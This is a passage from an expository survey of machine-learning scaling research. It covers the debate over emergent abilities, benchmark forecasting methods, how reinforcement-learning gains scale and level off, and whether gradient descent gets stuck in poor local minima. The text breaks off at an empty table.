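Researchers had already argued at length about breakthrough scaling under the name "emergence". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

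Performance on a task may improve in larger models even if it has not improved with scale so far. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and without the changes they had proposed.

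Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a task takes 10 independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, the chance of success is p^10.

| Chance that each step is right (p) | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 10 are right |
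|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

On ten-step problems, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.7 is a large improvement, but it barely shows on a chart of fully solved problems, while going from 0.7 to 0.95 looks like a breakthrough. Small tests make the effect worse. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 per step fully solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

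Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct string of digits, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. With many more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability, by however small a margin, and none otherwise. They concede that the steps in a real task are not independent, but the simple formula still matched the pattern of the results.

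Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows gradual progress. For forecasting, the answer depends on what the user needs. The jump is real for someone adding up invoices, because a total with only nine of its ten digits correct is of no use to them.

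Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities, improved somewhat before the threshold, but this is weak evidence of learning, because a model that stops guessing confidently and gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent halves its average Brier score without knowing any more answers.

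Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that neither side had proposed. Most scaling charts have one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A chart with one run per size would jump where the runs happened to switch from the failing cluster to the successful one. With other seeds, it would jump somewhere else or look smooth.

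The clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure based on the loss. They also appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. The team reset the model's last attention layer and output layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one cluster of runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other cluster scored at least as well as guessing, as did all 80 runs of a model three times larger. The failed runs had settled on poor local optima, since other runs of the same network did clearly better. Training a frontier model 80 times from scratch would be too expensive, so nobody knows how often this happens at that size.

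*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures. It notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine discontinuities, so the two positions are closer than the word "mirage" suggests. The choice of metric explains many of the published jumps, but not all of them.

### Curves that turn or break

Inverse scaling is worse for a forecaster than a flat line, because the measured trend points the wrong way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by McKenzie and colleagues on tasks where performance falls with scale, and work by Wei and colleagues where it falls and then recovers in a U-shape. This could happen with a prompt that asks for a famous proverb with the last word changed. A small model that hasn't learned the proverb has no strong tendency to produce the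 usual ending. A larger model that has learned it well may produce the usual ending despite the instruction, while an even larger one may follow the instruction.

A U-shape can also come from averaging over runs. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that at some model sizes, average accuracy fell as models grew only because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept getting better.

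Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula flexible enough for all these shapes. It joins several power laws smoothly, so that a chart with logarithmic axes has straight segments with bends between them. With a single bend, or break, it is

y = a + b·C^(−c₀)·(1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the score or the loss, and C is compute. When C is well below the break at d, the last factor is close to 1, and y − a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When C is well above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradually the exponent changes. If c₀ and c₀ + c₁ have opposite signs, the curve reverses direction.

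This formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a good fit proves little. They report that it also extrapolates accurately. But if every measured model is far below the break, the last factor is nearly 1 for all of them, and the data contain almost no information about where the break is or what follows it.

### Attempts at better forecasts

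Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, dropped the intermediate step and predicted scores directly from compute. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the number of training tokens per parameter fixed at 20, the accuracy Q (adjusted so that guessing counts as zero) followed

−log Q = A/C^α

This law gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.2, a model that scores 2.6 per cent would reach 10 per cent with ten times the compute, then 23, 40, 56 and 69 per cent with each further tenfold increase. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted, but the argument about metrics leads to the same formula. If the loss per token falls as a power law and a task needs n correct tokens in a row, then −log Q is n times that loss, which is also a power law.

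They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 2.5 for a broken power law with one break. The simple law's largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison with the two-step method, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0 per cent, against 6.4 and 6.7 per cent for the two-step versions. The team attributed the two-step versions' larger errors to errors compounding from one step to the next.

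They also asked how large the fitted runs must be before a forecast can be trusted, and counted a forecast as a success if its relative error was below 10 per cent. This standard is looser for high scores than for low ones, since it allows an error of eight points on a score of 80 per cent but only one point on a score of 10 per cent. The compute needed to meet it varied by task, and the two-step methods needed much more than the direct law.

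These results are compatible with the 39 per cent figure because Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, where the measurements are noisiest. Their models trained on C4 alone did no better than chance on code and mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider literature, with simple power laws under controlled conditions and a lot of noise outside them.

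Hu and colleagues forecast task scores with a small neural network instead of a formula. The network uses a model's scores during the first 20 per cent of a training run, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. They trained it on 9,504 score curves from public models. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to each task, even though the curve's predictions used the true future loss. The network also picked the better of two training runs 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the curve.

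Averaging the loss over tokens throws away useful information, as Hu and colleagues suspected, but the separate token probabilities accounted for only about a tenth of their method's improvement. The rest came from learning how scores usually develop. The method needs a run that has already started, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start a larger run. They also tested it only on classification tasks, which leaves out writing and most coding.

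A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the text of a correct solution fairly well. Patel and colleagues therefore measured how well models predict each token of solutions written by experts or by stronger models. A combination of these measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary loss. In a separate test, measures of this kind roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold range of compute within training runs.

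van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with scores near zero by making the problems easier. They gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had the solution influence each choice of token. With enough help even small models got some problems right, and accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. The team then fitted one formula to compute and help together, and used it to predict what a large model would score with no help.

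This method used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict a GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Wei and colleagues had said that this kind of ability could not be predicted by simply extrapolating, but it became predictable once someone found a measurement on which small models do not all score zero. However, the large models in this test already existed, whereas OpenAI made its forecast for GPT-4 in advance.

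## How reinforcement learning scales, and where it levels off

Reinforcement learning trains a model directly on task scores, so a developer can forecast those scores without converting from a loss. Unlike the pretraining curves, an RL chart usually shows the score of a single run as training continues.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical setup. At each step, the model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 answers to each, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. A program checks each final answer against the known solution. The update then makes an answer more likely if it did better than the model's other answers to the same problem, and less likely if it did worse.

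Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The step changes the parameters θ in the direction that increases

Σ aᵢ · log p_θ(answer i | problem)

where aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. Most methods add refinements, such as rescaling the advantages and limiting the size of the change. The score covers the whole answer, so a foolish detour in a right answer becomes more likely along with the good steps, and training relies on many samples to average this out. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

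### Why the curve is S-shaped

That last fact suggests that progress on a problem should be slow, then fast, then slow again. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, only 15 per cent of its groups of 16 answers will contain both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 50 per cent, nearly every group is mixed, and at 99 per cent the share falls back to 15 per cent. A pass rate also has to stay between 0 and 1.

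Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. If g is the share of the total gain made so far, the formula becomes

g/(1 − g) = (C/C_mid)^B

In the largest run B was 1.7, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied g/(1 − g) by 50. On this curve, a run goes from 2 per cent of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid to 98 per cent at ten times C_mid, a hundredfold increase in compute.

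A power law for the pass rate, R = A − D/C^B, also has a ceiling, and it agrees with the S-curve when C is much larger than C_mid. But at low compute the power law gives pass rates below zero, so anyone fitting it has to discard the early part of a run, and even the largest run had only about 75 measurements. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 1.0, meaning every problem solved. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the estimate fell to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

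The law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores is also an S-shaped curve, but its ceiling is always 100 per cent. The reinforcement learning study estimates the ceiling instead, and its most interesting results are about what raises or lowers it.

### Ceilings that more compute does not lift

The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team kept 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems out of training and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps. They then combined the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the extrapolation. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run also matched the scores up to 45,000.

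This is good evidence that a stable run stays on its curve, but the extrapolation was only twofold on the smaller model and about threefold on the larger, compared with ten-thousandfold for GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its beginning, not the result of a new and larger run, and their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Some changes to the training recipe raised the fitted ceiling, including one that reduced rounding error. In large RL systems, one group of chips writes the answers and another updates the model. The two groups run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. Each update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so the mismatch affects training. When Khatri and colleagues had both groups calculate the network's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers, the fitted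 ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

If both figures are right, no amount of compute would have taken the original recipe to 0.55. The run would have settled on a poor local optimum, but its developer, seeing the gains shrink, might have concluded that the model, or RL in general, had reached its limit. The curve alone doesn't show whether the model or the recipe sets the ceiling.

The figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from runs of a few thousand GPU-hours, and the original recipe became unstable at about 3,500. Repeated ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by about 0.015 either way, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.61 is much too large to be chance. But the precision fix may not have the same effect in another recipe. When the team removed it from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, although the larger model did worse.

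Most single changes to the finished recipe affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling. Larger batches and longer answers did raise it, but they slowed early progress. A developer who compares recipes in short runs can therefore pick the one that ends up worse. Model size also mattered a great deal, as the larger model passed the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller one used.

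*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the formula to interpret results, not as a universal law. A higher benchmark score may come from a higher ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling, or a change in the measurement. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to the share of training problems solved so far. It notes that the true ceiling can't be observed, so it uses fitted ceilings only to supplement long runs.

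### How a model narrows onto a few strategies

A run can level off because the model stops trying different things. RL tends to concentrate the model's policy, which is its probabilities over possible answers, on whatever already works most often.

Suppose a model attempts a problem with strategy X 60 per cent of the time, Y 30 per cent and Z 10 per cent. X and Y always work and earn a reward of 1, while Z always fails and earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. In the simplest version of the method, each strategy has a score that determines its probability, and a step changes that score in proportion to the strategy's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This product is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for X, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for Y and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 for Z. X and Y are equally good, but X's score rises twice as much because the model uses it twice as often, and its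 lead grows with every step.

Sampling makes this worse. A strategy that the model uses 1 per cent of the time turns up in 15 per cent of groups of 16 answers, and one that it uses 0.1 per cent of the time turns up in fewer than 2 per cent. If a strategy doesn't turn up, the model can't receive a reward for it. (Image generators can also lose variety, by producing only a few kinds of picture.)

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the narrowing directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the original on 240 questions from six benchmarks, taking 16 answers from each model per question. A language model described each answer's main strategy and grouped answers that used the same one. The answers carried no label showing which model wrote them. The average number of strategies per question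 fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

Using fewer strategies can be an improvement. One coding problem was to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The original model used three methods, including a slow one that checks pairs one by one, while the RL model used binary search, a much faster method, all 16 times. But in a second run, with coding problems added to the training, the model lost a method it needed. The original model had solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After RL, it failed all 1,024 times because every program it wrote was too slow.

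In the same comparison, 487 of the mathematics-trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7 per cent) used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. The original model may still have had those strategies. A strategy that it used in 5 per cent of its answers would be missing from a batch of 16 answers 44 per cent of the time, so a second batch from the original model would also contain some strategies that were missing from the first.

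### Does RL teach anything new?

Researchers compare models by Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N sampled attempts, to find out whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For example, suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time, and after RL it solves 60 of them 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 48 per cent, while Pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 60 per cent.

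Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, RL models beat their base models (the same models before RL) when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, Pass@1 (the success rate with one attempt) on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while Pass@256 (the rate of at least one success in 256 attempts) fell.

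Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning if it tries often enough. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to produce code that passes all its tests. Yue and colleagues also raised the randomness of the RL model's sampling until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, which helped a little but did not close the gap.

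They concluded that current RL methods keep a model's reasoning within the limits of its base model. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. They left open whether much more RL would change the result. Khatri and colleagues cite a study, ProRL, in which a long RL run produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

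Cheng and colleagues found movement in both directions. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
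| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Several of these differences are weak evidence. Each AIME has only 30 questions, and the fall in 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. GPQA is multiple choice, so random guessing would also score close to 100 per cent at 1,024 attempts. The rise on BoxNet, where the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, is large and is stronger evidence. After the same training, Google's Gemma 3 also solved more BoxNet problems at 1,024 attempts (30 per cent, up from 16), although its Pass@1 fell from 9.1 to 7.3. The training data also mattered. Adding coding problems raised Qwen's Pass@1 on CodeContests to 31.6 per cent, but its Pass@1024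 fell to 60.5, below its score before training.

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues analysed a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. They proved that RL can raise or lower Pass@N just by changing how often the model chooses strategies it already has. At a given N, problems with a success rate of around 1/N matter most. If RL raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10 per cent to nearly 100. If RL suppresses the only strategy that works, the model stops solving the problem.

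This removes much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues' result holds on some benchmarks but fails on others, particularly where the base model rarely succeeds. Pass@N can't show whether an ability was absent or very rare, but the distinction can matter little in practice. Gemma solved one BoxNet problem in none of 1,024 attempts before RL and in 749 afterwards. Perhaps the base model could have produced a suitable plan, but too rarely for a user to find it.

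Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied RL in chess, where a program can list every legal move and calculate the model's probability for each. They pretrained small language models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves with a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already ranked first. Pass@1 rose steadily, while Pass@16 stayed nearly flat in all but the smallest model. The strengthening of wrong moves is worrying because the model then samples the correct move less and less.

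### How far the fitted curves extend

Most RL runs stop long before the S-curve flattens, and over a short stretch an S-curve is nearly straight. Several teams therefore fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Shen and colleagues used such a line because their runs were too short to identify a ceiling. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in this way with the number of RL steps. The line must eventually bend, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

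Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding levelled off and stayed closer to the S-curve. The first 200 steps gave no reliable sign of this difference. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics, the subject of most of the training, and for average scores, but much less so for individual coding and planning benchmarks.

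They also proved that, in their simplified model, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. This helps explain why both fit so well, but it doesn't justify a long extrapolation. A good fit also doesn't determine the ceiling. For one run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fitting the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5 per cent when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 per cent when they measured it in training steps.

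### Is RL an inefficient use of compute?

Scaling RL may be an inefficient use of compute even when a run is well below its ceiling. Toby Ord argued this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on AIME from about 33 to 66 per cent. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers, raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain, which means 10,000 times the RL compute to match 100 times the inference compute. The o3 chart was roughly consistent with this, with the score rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

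Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. By existing estimates, that improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute, which would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute to match. The RL figure is much less certain than the inference figure because it combines two rough exchange rates.

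Scaling up RL had been cheap until then because it started from almost nothing. If RL adds 1 per cent to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL brings the total to only 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord, who thought pretraining had already stalled, expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL after GPT-5.

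In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord suggested that RL is inefficient because it gives a model much less information per token than pretraining does. Ord estimated that each token in pretraining provides about 3 bits. In RL with pass-or-fail scoring, a whole answer provides at most one bit, and an answer may run to 10,000 tokens or, on long tasks, a million. Ord acknowledged that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be worth more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

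But this can't be the full explanation. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute for every gain, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart and keep the same slope. The slope falls only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on. Longer answers could have that effect. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, so a score that rises with the logarithm of steps rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

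In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI accepted much of Ord's argument but not his numbers. It agreed that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do. But the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better algorithm can change the slope. Epoch AI pointed to Khatri and colleagues' comparison of recipes, in which ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a widely used earlier method. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100. However, that comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO.

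Epoch AI also disputed how long the higher inference bills would last. It estimated very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, a score of about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because the later model cost more per token. This answers Ord's worry about the cost of using a model better than it answers the claim about the slope of RL training.

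In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues were able to try many ways of dividing compute between pretraining and RL. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL improved weak starting models only slightly. The best share for RL grew with total compute, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million parameters. This suggests that RL does not always give a poorer return on compute than pretraining, although these models were tiny and played only chess.

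Pretraining also made RL more productive. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value, and models pretrained on more data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics when they started RL from 14 points in the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter language model. The slope Ord read off OpenAI's charts therefore depends on both the base model and the RL algorithm, and a developer can improve both.

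## Whether gradient descent gets stuck in large networks

A flaw in the recipe can make a reinforcement learning run level off too early. Researchers long worried about a more basic problem, that training any neural network would get stuck at a poor solution because the network's loss is not convex. A convex function is shaped like a bowl, so it has no bad local minima, and small enough downhill steps lead to the bottom. On a non-convex function, a run can get stuck in a poor local minimum, as in the earlier one-parameter example.

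In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the worry that gradient descent would get stuck seemed justified, because networks were small and training them was unreliable. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that this reputation helped push the field towards kernel machines and boosting, whose losses are convex. Kawaguchi (2016) adds in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that theoretical results reinforced the worry, including a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network can be intractable in the worst case. But people who trained larger networks noticed that repeated runs performed about equally well, even though they ended at different parameter values.

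### Why saddles should outnumber bad minima

One explanation is that gradient descent can move in a huge number of directions in a large network. At a point where the slope is zero, a network with n parameters has n principal curvatures, and at an ordinary local minimum all of them are upward. If each were independently as likely to be upward as downward, the chance that all n were upward would be 2^(−n), which is one in four for two parameters, about one in a million for 20, and about 10^(−301) for 1,000. Nearly every flat point in a large network would then be a saddle, with at least one direction leading down.

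Unlike flips of a fair coin, real curvatures are not independent, because they come from a single matrix built from the same weights and data. Their odds of being positive also depend on the loss. Dauphin and colleagues' *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* draws on results by Bray and Dean about random functions of many variables. In those functions, the whole spread of curvatures shifts upwards as the loss falls, until every curvature is positive at the global minimum.

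If the coins are loaded so that each of a million independent directions has a 99.9999 per cent chance of pointing up, the chance that they all do is 37 per cent. So the argument can't show that minima are rare in general. It supports the narrower claim that, in these random functions, a flat point far above the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle, and nearly all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible.

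Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small real network with one hidden layer, using shrunken images of digits and everyday objects. They searched for flat points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles as well as minima. The share of downhill directions at these points rose with the loss, closely following a curve. The curvatures did not follow the distribution the theory predicts, and a great many were close to zero.

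Those near-zero curvatures explain how a saddle can be mistaken for a minimum. Near a saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle along a downhill direction by 1 + η|λ|, where η is the learning rate and λ the curvature. If η is 0.1 and λ is −0.001, the distance grows by 0.01 per cent per step and takes about 23,000 steps to grow tenfold. The loss hardly changes in that time, even though a downhill direction exists.

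### The spin-glass analogy

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a similar picture from the structure of a network. Theirs used ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The output of such a network is a sum over all the routes from an input to the output. Each route contributes the input multiplied by every weight along the way, or nothing if a neuron on the route is off. This looks a lot like the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins:

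E(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) · … · w(i_H)

H is the number of layers of weights, Λ is the number of distinct weights, and the X's are independent random numbers.

Deriving this formula from the network requires some strong assumptions. The input at the start of each route has to be a separate random number, although in a real network many routes start from the same input. Every route must be on with the same probability, whatever the input. Most weights must be redundant, with the rest spread evenly over the network, and the sum of their squares has to stay fixed.

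Given all that, Choromanska and colleagues could apply theorems about spin glasses that Auffinger and colleagues had proved. When Λ is large, nearly all the local minima lie in a band just above the global minimum, and any flat point above the band is almost certainly a saddle with many downhill directions. With three layers of weights, by their formulas, the lowest energy is about −1.657 per weight and the top of the band is about −1.633, a gap of 1.5 per cent. Gradient descent should stop near the top of the band. Getting from there to the global minimum would take exponentially long and reduce the energy very little.

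Kawaguchi pointed out a serious problem with the analogy, which is that the target outputs and the nonlinearity have dropped out of the formula. The formula therefore gives the same landscape whether a network is learning to recognise digits or memorising random labels, so it can't explain why networks are harder to train on some tasks than others.

The experiments don't depend on those assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks from random starting points on digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons. Small networks often ended with a poor test loss. The losses of larger networks were closer together, even after rescaling to make the sizes comparable. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss mattered less for performance on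 new digits as networks grew.

When runs from different starting points end with similar results, the starting point matters little in a large network, but the runs could all be missing the same better solution. Choromanska and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, and it did no better than gradient descent. This is somewhat reassuring, though the problem they used was very small.

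### Theorems in both directions

Kawaguchi proved that, under mild conditions on the data, linear networks of any depth or width trained with a squared-error loss have no local minima worse than the global minimum. A linear network has several layers of weights but no nonlinearity between them. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x. If it is trained to output x, its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The only other point where the gradient is zero is a = b = 0, a saddle point with a curvature of +2 in one direction and −2 in another.

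Adding a third weight gives the loss (abc − 1)². Every second derivative is now zero at the origin, although increasing all three weights together still lowers the loss. Kawaguchi showed that saddles with no negative curvature exist in all linear networks with two or more hidden layers. Training can therefore be slow even where no bad minimum exists.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result, under certain conditions, to any loss that is convex and differentiable in the network's output. It also shows that the result can fail if the loss is not differentiable. But a linear network computes only a linear function, however deep it is. Kawaguchi's version for ReLU networks again assumes that whether a route is on is independent of the input.

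For nonlinear networks, the positive theorems require very wide layers. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. A spurious valley is a region that contains no global minimum and that no path can leave without going uphill. With that many neurons, the hidden layer can give the examples patterns of activity distinct enough for the output weights to fit any set of targets, and the loss is convex in those weights.

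Language models are nowhere near that wide. A transformer layer has thousands or tens of thousands of neurons, while the training text contains trillions of tokens. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter, so it was not over-parameterised even by the looser standard of having more parameters than training tokens.

Even simple networks can have bad local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated targets with a network of k ReLU neurons and trained a second network to reproduce them. A second network with k neurons can match the first exactly, so its lowest possible loss is zero. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes. Where a run stopped at a higher loss, they used exact arithmetic to check that the slope was almost zero and the curvature was clearly positive in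 every direction, which proves that a bad local minimum is very close by.

| Neurons in the target network | Runs ending at a bad minimum, same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
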